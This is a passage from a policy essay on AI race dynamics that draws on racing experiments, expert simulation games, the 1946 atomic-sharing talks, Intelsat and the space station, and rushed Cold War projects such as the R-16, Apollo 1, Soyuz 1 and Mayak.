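Both mechanisms could be at work in a race to build AI. A state that has fallen behind needs more chips, engineers and electricity to catch up, and the experiments on investment suggest that it might slow down or drop out. Skipping safety tests costs much less than buying these, so a trailing state that stays in the race has reason to cut the tests first. In the game of Fernández Domingos and Han, Unsafe play was faster, riskier and better paid, which left trailing players little reason to give up.

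The results for players who were level fit the models better. Kassab and Xie's players tried hardest when neither was ahead, and in the 2013 model a race in which everyone's capability is public is most dangerous when the leaders are close. But neither Kassab and Xie nor Aghion and colleagues gave players a safety precaution to drop, so their experiments don't show whether players who try harder also take less care over safety.

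Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they had benefited from the other side's knowledge. If that holds outside the laboratory, two separate national projects that exchanged research could both speed up.

### Games with experts and officials

In simulation games, people with relevant experience play governments and companies. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, has the longest record of these games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

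Four teams typically play governments, such as China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked, and his team considers in-person games more instructive than the online version.

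TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Every team was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work). Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

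The American team's decision is weak but real evidence about how experienced people think under pressure. The greater danger to Taiwan, however, was the moderator's decision. A moderator with another view of Chinese policy could have announced that the ban had brought China to the negotiating table. Even an exact count of how many of the 43 games ended in racing or in cooperation would therefore partly reflect the judgement of the people who ran them. Facilitators can recognise recurring patterns, but they may remember the dramatic games best.

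The framing of a game can also push players towards racing. Axios describes the players of Intelligence Rising as key actors "in the AI race". Fernández Domingos and Han told their volunteers that they were competing for "technological supremacy". People who have read such instructions may compete because that seems to be the point of the exercise. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race has the same effect on real governments.

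Serving officials have taken part in other exercises, but many of these begin after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises at RAND in which 119 participants, including senior government officials, had to respond to a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. This tests how a government handles a crisis, but shows little about whether it would have raced beforehand.

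RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a related exercise, bears on whether rivals can slow down together. In the part about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can respond to its rival's moves because it eventually sees them correctly. But a real government that mistook an accident for an attack might speed up or retaliate when both sides had reason to pause.

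According to the news digest *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Jake Sullivan, then the White House national security adviser, organised a 2022 simulation of how an AI arms race between the United States and China might end. The results are classified.

### From volunteers to governments

The players in the paid race were strangers with identical instructions. They did not disagree over values, and each wanted only the larger payment. In a race of average length, a winner who escaped a setback earned between 110 and 122 units, while a loser earned between 5 and 17. That gap corresponds to an enmity of roughly 0.9 on the scale of Armstrong and colleagues. The experiment illustrates that a prize for coming first can give players a strong reason to mind losing even when they are not hostile to each other.

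The experiment cannot measure how much competition lowers safety, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

The game departs most from the race argument in how it treats losers. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser of the race was safe. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best reply to an opponent who always plays Unsafe is to stay half a step behind and let the opponent take the risk. In a nine-round race, this strategy earns 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for keeping level. A state cannot protect itself this way if its rival's system might cause a disaster everywhere.

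The small stakes make the results harder to interpret, because they could lead players to take either more or less risk than governments would. Someone playing for £2 may gamble out of curiosity, whereas a government risking its country's survival would presumably think harder. But winning would also be worth far more to the government. Unlike officials, the volunteers also didn't have to persuade colleagues, legislatures or voters.

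The volunteers saw every move their opponent made but could not make agreements. Governments, by contrast, can negotiate for years while knowing little about what happens in each other's laboratories. Copying an opponent is the behaviour most likely to carry over to governments, because experimenters have found it in many other repeated games. It can spread restraint as well as recklessness, but only if each side can see what the other is doing. A state that wrongly believes its rival has dropped its precautions may drop its own.

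The race argument begins with a choice between directing one system together and building one each, but no published experiment appears to offer players that choice. A fairly simple experiment could do so by having two players bargain over a joint project and race only if they failed to agree. The experimenter could give some pairs opposed goals for the project, privately tell players in other pairs that they were likely to win a race, and let one player in a third set seize the finished system.

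This experiment could test the bargaining theory. As in the earlier lottery example, players with opposed goals should still agree to share unless they are too confident of winning or too afraid of seizure. If evenly matched players refused to share even when seizure was impossible, that would be direct evidence that value disagreement causes racing.

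## Past attempts by states to share a powerful technology

No historical case isolates value disagreement as cleanly as that experiment would, but two decisions the United States made about atomic energy in the summer of 1946 provide a rough test. It offered to put the technology under international control together with the Soviet Union, whose government wanted a very different world. It also passed a law that ended its wartime bomb partnership with Britain, one of its closest allies. The offer to the Soviet Union failed, as expected if opposed values prevent sharing, but the partnership with Britain should have lasted if shared values secure it. Two later space projects make the pattern less clear. The Soviet Union stayed out of the satellite network Intelsat, but Russians and Americans have run the International Space Station together through years of hostility.

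### A plan for joint ownership

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson to work out a policy for controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired its group of technical advisers, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. The advisers set out their plan in March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two chairmen.

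The advisers thought that inspection alone could not stop states from making bombs. The early stages of producing nuclear fuel are the same whether the fuel will end up in a power station or a weapon, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the solution. A new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. States could still do research and run power stations with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. (This treatment doesn't actually work, though experts at the time believed it did.)

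The Authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement broke down. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts how one participant in the drafting imagined a violation. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to seize an Authority plant and throw out its international staff. He still needs about a year to make a bomb, and by then the other members have gone to war with him using conventional weapons. The plan relied on this year of warning for protection, rather than on punishing offenders.

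The advisers wanted to leave out the order in which countries would give things up, because they thought that writing distrust into the plan was bad tactics. Acheson's committee made them add a section on it. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their bombs in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. The report accepted that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but left the date to the American government.

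### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought a warning was too little protection. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who broke the rules. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working.

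Wu shows that the Acheson–Lilienthal report had already made control of raw materials the first step, although Zaidi and Dafoe count an early survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes to it. Baruch's main addition was punishment that no state could veto. In either version, the Americans would learn where the Soviet Union's uranium was before giving up anything important, and could then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. Under the plan, it would give up both at once, while the Americans kept their bombs, factories, aircraft and bases.

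Wallace also thought the veto did not matter, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch's demand made agreement harder. The United States had itself supported the veto when the United Nations was founded, because it did not want other countries to order its troops into battle. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department and believed the Soviet Union saw the demand as an attack on the whole postwar settlement.

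On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, an N.Z. Press Association report from that week, states would first outlaw making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Only the United States had bombs to destroy. States would have six months to pass laws punishing violations, and committees would study how to exchange scientific information and prevent harmful uses. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

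The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that in July he also told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He denied that his plan left punishment entirely to national governments, saying the Security Council could impose sanctions. However, the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto sanctions against themselves.

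The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet case was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Gromyko later accepted that these bodies could decide some matters by majority vote, but not punishment. His government would allow only periodic inspections, however, and never agreed to have inspectors stationed permanently in the country.

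The commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's main demands, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called this a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishment as the only major point still in dispute. But the plan had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy's information office (OSTI), the plan was dead by early 1947. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

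### Why the talks failed

Some explanations start with ideology. Wu writes that the two powers' basic ideologies were "intrinsically at odds" and concludes that each side's plan reflected its idea of a desirable world order as well as its national interests. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. If ideology was the main cause, the episode supports Critch and Russell's claim that states will build separately if they cannot agree on aims.

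The delegates argued mostly about who should disarm first, who could inspect whom and who could block a punishment. They spent little time arguing about what atomic energy should be for. Both governments said they wanted power stations, scientific research and a ban on the bomb. Two states with identical ideals might have had the same argument if one had all the bombs and the other had the larger army.

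Either order of inspection and disarmament would have left one side exposed. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories while American bombers were still armed. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that others weren't building them. Bechhoefer thought that by January 1947 American demobilisation had gone so far that even Soviet acceptance of the Baruch Plan would have left the United States "naked".

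The governments could in principle have exchanged many small concessions. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let each stage begin before the previous one was complete. But Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month, which angered Truman, and he had to put them back. Zaidi and Dafoe add that small steps are hard to balance when the two sides disagree about their own strength and the value of each step.

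They also find Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb. Disclosure was risky for the Americans too. Before the talks began, they had published a general account of how they built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who supported its publication, believed it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, and the account helped the Soviet programme.

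Other historians doubt that either government seriously wanted a deal. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his bombs too. The Wilson Center suggests that Stalin followed the talks closely because he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of that year, his administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

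Wu's account is consistent with neglect as well as cynicism. American officials worked hard to design an effective system, but paid little attention to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. The scientific advisers in Washington and those at the United Nations both said they were not responsible for the politics. The diplomats then treated the scientists' conclusions as technical facts that the Soviet Union had to accept.

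The lack of interest in a deal makes sense if both governments expected to do well without one. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Stalin thought he could catch up, or offset the American bomb with larger conventional forces. Neither government seems to have feared an arms race much, though several scientists had warned of one. The world's stock of atomic weapons then grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

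In the lottery example, two states with completely opposed aims still prefer a deal because both know that a race may end in disaster. In 1946, the most powerful people on each side did not share this view of the danger. They disagreed with the scientists about the facts, and the two governments could have made the same mistake even if they had shared an ideology.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that many people in the United States and Britain, including American generals such as Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The American government did not try this. The public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and planners did not know where the best targets were.

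The two governments' values are hard to separate from their distrust. American planners worried about what the Soviet Union would do with a military advantage partly because of what they thought it wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have saved the plan. They think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, equal military strength or leaders who were much more afraid of a race. Equal strength and greater fear would not have required either side to change its values, so the failure is only weak evidence that value disagreement prevents sharing.

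### Allies who stopped sharing

Britain started the first organised programme to build an atomic bomb, then moved its scientists into the larger American one as the junior partner. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which committed the two countries to work together during the war. A year later, the two leaders signed a second document promising full collaboration after the war. In November 1945, Truman accepted "full and effective cooperation" in principle.

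This promise lasted less than six months. In April 1946, the British asked for more of the help they believed they had been promised. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, not help with building and running production plants. That August, he signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which made it illegal for American officials to honour the agreements as the British understood them.

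According to Wu, Truman refused partly because the United Nations Charter would not have allowed the two countries to keep a new agreement secret, and the United States was about to publicly propose international control. Its plan to share atomic energy with everyone thus contributed to its decision to stop sharing it with Britain. Domestic politics also mattered. Many members of Congress wanted to guard what they saw as an American secret, and news of a Soviet spy ring broke while they were debating the law.

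Sharing a secret with an ally is risky even if the ally has the same aims, because the ally may not be able to keep it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to the American project with the British team, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. The allies also had competing interests. The Quebec Agreement let the American president decide what commercial advantages Britain could gain from the work after the war, because his advisers suspected that British industry wanted to profit from American spending.

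Britain restarted its own programme and tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958. By then, Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had alarmed Americans by launching the first satellite. Congress changed the law to let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and the two countries signed a defence agreement that July.

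The political values of the United States and Britain changed little between 1943 and 1958, so they cannot explain why sharing stopped and then started again. A much bigger change was that the United States had less to lose by sharing. In 1946, American help would have given Britain something it could not yet make. By 1958, Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without help, and a stronger ally had become more useful against the Soviet Union. This fits Powell's condition for a failed bargain, since sharing is hardest when it would greatly change the balance of power.

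Shared values did, however, help the United States and Britain build separate bombs without racing each other. Britain had reasons to hurry, including the Soviet threat and its own prestige, but it did not expect an American attack. This suggests that shared values may have less effect on whether states share a technology than on what happens if they don't. If the same is true of AI, it would weaken the first step of Critch and Russell's argument and strengthen the second, because separate systems are more likely to lead to a race when each state fears what the other will do with its system.

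### Satellites and a space station

Intelsat began in August 1964, when the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members owned shares that reflected how much they expected to use the network, and their votes depended on their shares. The American company Comsat started with 61% of the shares and managed the system.

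The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. It objected to an organisation that an American company controlled, and it made so few international telephone calls that its share of the votes would have been tiny. In 1971, it founded a rival network, Intersputnik, with eight allies, and gave each member one vote. Values may have contributed to this split, but the dispute over votes would have been enough to cause it. China, also a communist state, joined Intelsat in 1977.

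The United States also discouraged its allies from building satellites alone. France and West Germany were members of Intelsat but wanted their own communications satellites. The United States agreed to launch these satellites only if they did not compete with Intelsat commercially. This condition helped persuade European governments to develop the Ariane rocket, so that they could launch satellites without American permission.

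None of these separate systems caused an arms race, because a second telephone network does not threaten the owners of the first. In 1971, the American and Soviet governments even agreed to improve the emergency hotline between their capitals by sending one circuit through Intelsat and another through Soviet satellites. Each government could still reach the other if one system failed.

The International Space Station is a closer partnership. The United States and its partners invited Russia to join in 1993, when relations were good. The United States did so partly to give Russian rocket engineers an alternative to selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. Under an agreement signed in 1998, each partner keeps legal control of the parts it registers and of its own crew members, so nobody had to decide who owned the whole station.

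The Russian and American sections of the International Space Station depend on each other. The Russian section has engines that keep the station in orbit, and the American section supplies much of the electricity. When an accident grounded the American space shuttles in 2003, Russian capsules carried crews to and from the station. The partnership continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The head of the Russian space agency announced in 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024, but the following year Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

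The International Space Station shows that a partnership can continue after relations between its members worsen, but China's exclusion suggests that hostile states might not start one. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, largely because Congress feared that China would acquire American technology. China has since built its own space station.

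### Comparing the four cases

The table compares the cases on five points that could affect whether states share.

| | International atomic control | Anglo-American bomb project | Intelsat | Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in values | Wide | Narrow | Wide between the Americans and the Soviet Union, narrow among most founders | Fairly narrow at the start, wide later |
| Military stakes | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |
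| Can partners check on each other? | Not without opening Soviet territory | Yes on joint work, but leaks were hard to detect | Yes, since members can see whether calls go through | Yes, since crews live and work together |
| Can they divide it? | Plants yes, the American monopoly no | Yes, but nobody can take knowledge back | Easily, by shares and circuits | Easily, by separately owned parts |
| Could a member continue alone? | Yes, and both powers did | Yes, at once for the United States and later for Britain | The Soviet Union could, most members could not | Only with great difficulty |
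| Outcome | No agreement | Sharing ended in 1946 and resumed in 1958 | Lasting network without the Soviet Union | Lasting partnership with Russia |

Differences in values between states are a poor predictor of whether sharing lasted. Britain lost access to American bomb technology despite being a close ally, while Russia remained a partner in the space station even when it was nearly an enemy. Military stakes are a better predictor, since both attempts to share atomic technology broke down and both space projects lasted. Whether a state could continue alone also predicts the outcomes fairly well. The United States could drop Britain in 1946 because it no longer needed British scientists, but it could not have removed Russia from the space station without finding another way to keep the station in orbit.

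Four cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most. Five factors with two possible values each allow 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most four. Low military stakes also coincide with easy checking and easy division, so nobody can separate their effects. No case combines very high military stakes with partners who could not continue alone, so the cases do not test whether mutual dependence can hold a dangerous project together.

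These are also famous episodes whose outcomes are already known, and a different set of cases could lead to a different conclusion. The two atomic cases are not independent, because American plans for international control contributed to the break with Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. On that basis, the strongest evidence from 1946 concerns optimism and the fear of being exposed first, since both appear in what officials wrote at the time.

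### How an AI system that acts by itself differs

People remained in charge of the technology in all four cases. Reactors and communications satellites do not decide whom to help, and the partners in the Space Station can discuss each new problem as it comes up. None of these arrangements required the partners to agree beforehand on what a machine should do when their interests conflicted. Critch and Russell's argument depends on such an agreement.

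The dispute over the veto is the closest parallel to sharing an AI system. Baruch wanted governments to agree in advance to a punishment that none of them could later block, even if it fell on them. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States had refused something similar when it originally supported the veto. Both governments were reluctant to give up the final decision, and a shared AI system that acted by itself would require them to give it up on many more questions.

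A state could also take over a shared AI system much faster than it could have made a bomb with a seized atomic plant. The ruler of Ruritania needs about a year to build a bomb with the plant he stole. A government that copied an AI model could run it as soon as it had enough suitable computers. Spreading the hardware across several countries, as the Authority would have spread its plants, would not restore that year of warning if one country could copy the whole model.

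Copying could also make a break-up less dangerous, because neither state would be left with nothing if both held complete copies. But each could then easily continue alone, unlike the partners in the Space Station. States that wanted that kind of mutual dependence would need the divided hardware described earlier, which neither could run alone.

Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, some of which make AI harder to control. Private companies develop most of it, it has many civilian uses, and its dangers are harder to picture than those of nuclear weapons, which have already destroyed two cities. Outsiders can also detect nuclear tests more easily than progress in AI. But Zaidi and Dafoe also argued in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

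Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. This may be part of why the United States could share with Britain in 1958 without losing much, since it already had a large arsenal and Britain had bombs of its own. They see no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being valuable. If there is none, a leading state may never be able to share its best system without giving up a significant advantage.

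## Safety in the nuclear and space races

After the 1946 talks failed, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons separately, and from the late 1950s they also competed in space. Investigators and historians have reconstructed several accidents from these races in enough detail to show what managers hurried, who gave the orders and which warnings they had. It is harder to tell why they hurried, because besides competition with the other superpower, there were also deadlines that came from public holidays, rival designers and promises to politicians.

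### The R-16 explosion, October 1960

On 24 October 1960, a new Soviet missile called the R-16 exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, the site now known as Baikonur. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces.

The Soviet Union's R-7 intercontinental missile took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch, which made it a poor weapon. According to a history from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, the Soviets hurried to build a replacement because American missiles in Europe could already reach Soviet territory. The target date, however, was set by the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Nedelin and the new missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, wanted a successful launch to present to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for the occasion. Yangel sent the missile to the launch site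 in September with many technical problems unsolved.

The crew filled the missile's tanks on 23 October. Fuel began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers considered acceptable. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes and let corrosive propellant into the pipes, so the crew had to launch the missile within two days. They had no procedure for draining it, and it could not have flown after being drained.

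General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the launch site, later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and that his superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that a nuclear war would leave no time for such things. *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's NASA history of the Soviet space programme, recounts that the commission Nedelin chaired ordered the crew to make repairs with the tanks full.

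Witnesses remember at least two calls from the Kremlin on the day of the launch, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the missile would fly. Nedelin sat on a chair less than 20 metres from the pad, and about 250 people were nearby. Workers had already connected the missile's batteries and opened the fuel lines of its upper stage, so when other technicians reset a switch that earlier tests had left in the wrong position, the upper engine started. Its flame burned through the full tank below.

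The official count eventually reached 92 dead. NASA's history gives 126 and cites other estimates as high as 165. A commission led by Leonid Brezhnev investigated the disaster. It blamed a design fault in the control system and overconfident managers, but punished nobody. It recommended better safety measures, but also wanted the pad repaired within 15 days and testing resumed in November. The next R-16 did not reach the launch site until January, so the attempt to save a few days delayed the programme by more than two months.

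The race explains why the Soviet government wanted the R-16 missile quickly, but it doesn't explain why Marshal Nedelin was sitting beside it. When an American Titan I missile exploded in California in December 1960, nobody was hurt. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* points out that the US Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket. Sending unneeded people away from the R-16 would hardly have delayed its launch. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, suggest that the main cause was a flawed safety management system that grew out of cultural and political values. Yangel, the R-16's designer, was also competing at home with Sergei Korolev, the designer of the R-7, for Khrushchev's favour.

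### The Apollo 1 fire, January 1967

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when a fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew could not pull it open against the pressure. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

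The review board never identified what started the fire. Its report, which Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* quotes, considered "some minor malfunction" the most probable cause.

NASA was working to meet President Kennedy's 1961 promise to land on the Moon before the decade ended. Kennedy made the promise six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, so competition with the Soviets helped create the deadline. By 1967, though, the United States was ahead in crewed flight.

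The warnings before the rehearsal were more general than the objection Nedelin overrode with the missile, and nobody is known to have ordered the rehearsal over a specific objection. In late 1965, a NASA team under General Samuel Phillips inspected North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* reports that the team found serious technical problems and had "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments on schedule and performance. The team complained as much about lateness as about quality, which could have encouraged the company to hurry. The astronauts had also asked for many changes to this version of the spacecraft. The nearest thing to a direct warning came in September 1966, when Hilliard Paige, a General Electric executive, wrote to NASA's spacecraft manager about the danger of a cabin fire.

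NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, and had used it on 16 crewed flights without a fire. NASA probably underestimated the danger as much because of this luck as because of the deadline.

### Soyuz 1, April 1967

In March 1967, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training Soviet cosmonauts, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts and that his country was not in a hurry. Less than seven weeks later, Vladimir Komarov died when his new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

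The Soyuz had never completed a successful test flight. The first of three uncrewed attempts ended with the spacecraft destroyed during its return, the second with an explosion that wrecked the launch pad, and the third with a hole in the heat shield. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reports that most of the engineers consulted recommended sending a crew next, although another uncrewed test was the obvious step. Ivan Prudnikov, a senior designer, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing. He and two generals who opposed the launch at different stages lost the vote.

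At a meeting nine days before the launch, technical heads reported at least 101 faults in Soyuz 1 and the second spacecraft due to join it in orbit. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he lacked confidence in the flight but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object". According to NASA's history, the hatch was so narrow that a cosmonaut in a spacesuit could barely get through it. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, and his superior at the ministry had earlier refused to widen it on the first spacecraft because this would take months, so the engineers moved the suit's backpack to the wearer's waist.

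Komarov died because his parachutes failed, through a fault that none of the objectors had suspected. Investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute's container and jammed the main parachute. The reserve then tangled with a smaller parachute that was still attached. Four drop tests had not revealed the fault. The uncrewed flights could not reveal it either, since the first spacecraft blew up before re-entry, the second never left the ground, and a hole in the third's heat shield let the pressure equalise. One more uncrewed flight, with an intact heat shield, would have had a good chance of exposing the fault.

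Engineers circulated another explanation, that factory workers had left the container uncovered during a heat treatment and its inside had become sticky. Under either explanation, the second spacecraft probably had the same fault. It was due to carry three more cosmonauts the next day, and stayed on the ground only because a solar panel on Soyuz 1 did not open in orbit and the sensors for pointing that spacecraft failed.

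How far political pressure was responsible is still disputed. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. The May Day holiday and a summit of communist leaders were approaching, and some Russian writers say that Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary who oversaw the space programme, pushed Mishin to fly before the summit. Mishin, who had his own reputation to protect, said in 1990 that officials had always shouted at his engineers to hurry, but denied that this led to mistakes.

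Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that, according to Mishin's notes, Komarov himself pressed for crewed flights as soon as possible, and that Mishin's deputy heard similar impatience from Yuri Gagarin, Komarov's backup. The American lead seems to explain why so many people in the programme wanted to take a risk, whether or not anyone forced them.

### What the Apollo pause cost

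After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for almost 21 months. Its engineers replaced flammable materials, designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin's air on the launch pad. Crewed flights resumed in October 1968, and the United States still won the race to the Moon when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

NASA's pause in crewed flights was less of a gamble than it looks, however. The Soviet Union suspended its own crewed flights after Komarov's death, and Benningfield (2017) says it took 18 months to redesign the Soyuz and return it to space. NASA was therefore alone in pausing for only the three months between the two accidents. According to Apollo Explorer, NASA announced plans for uncrewed flights a week after the fire, and these flights tested the Saturn V rocket while engineers rebuilt the crew's cabin. The lunar lander was also late and would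 have delayed a landing anyway.

NASA also stopped only after three people had died in a public programme that answered to Congress. A state that has had no accident may find it much harder to justify a pause. But in a project with many parts, fixing the most dangerous part need not delay the whole project for as long as the fix takes. The models of racing described earlier leave this out because they represent each competitor's progress as a single number.

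### Plutonium at Mayak

The Soviet plutonium works at Mayak, in the Urals, harmed people more slowly than the three accidents, which killed within seconds or days. It opened in 1948 to supply the first Soviet bombs. According to *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, workers in its main plants could receive substantial doses of radiation in the early years, while the technology was still being developed.

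The works also released radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river from which people drank. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* reports a total of 76 million cubic metres of waste containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity. About 95% of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. Forty-one villages with 23,500 inhabitants lay downstream, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. Later studies linked the exposure to additional cancers, but nobody can say which individual deaths it caused.

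Lavrenty Beria, then head of the secret police, ran the crash programme that Stalin started in 1945. The programme was plainly rushed because only the United States had the bomb. Releasing waste was part of how the works operated, so no single order explains the discharges as neatly as Nedelin's explains the R-16 disaster. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown describes managers who dumped waste in the river when the storage tanks were full rather than halt production.

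It is hard to blame the discharges on the race to build a first bomb, because the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 and most of the radioactivity entered the river after that. By the end of 1951, the managers had diverted most of the waste to a small lake and were still increasing production. The lake also became a serious hazard, but using it spared the villages much of the later waste. The managers could have switched earlier without giving up much plutonium. The race gave them a reason to hurry, but secrecy and a lack of concern for the villagers let them do so in an especially harmful way.

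| Case | What managers hurried | Who pressed for speed | Warning | Part played by the rival | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, 1960 | Repairs to a fuelled missile | Nedelin's commission, with calls from the Kremlin | Proposal to drain the missile | Reason for wanting the missile, but not for the date | 92 to 165 |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | A new spacecraft | NASA, to meet Kennedy's deadline | A letter about fire; inspectors' criticism of the builder | Reason for the original deadline | 3 |
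| Soyuz 1, 1967 | First crewed flight | Mishin and, reportedly, Ustinov | Three failed tests; three objectors | Strong, alongside political dates | 1 |
| Mayak, 1948–51 | Plutonium production | Beria's programme | Full storage tanks | Strong | Unknown |

### Safer weapons, and a disaster without a rival

The nuclear arms race also produced safety improvements. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies, so that nobody could use them without a code. In 1968, American designers adopted a standard requiring that, if an accident such as a fire or crash set off a weapon's explosives at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion be below one in a million. From the 1970s, new bombs contained components designed to fail safely in extreme heat.

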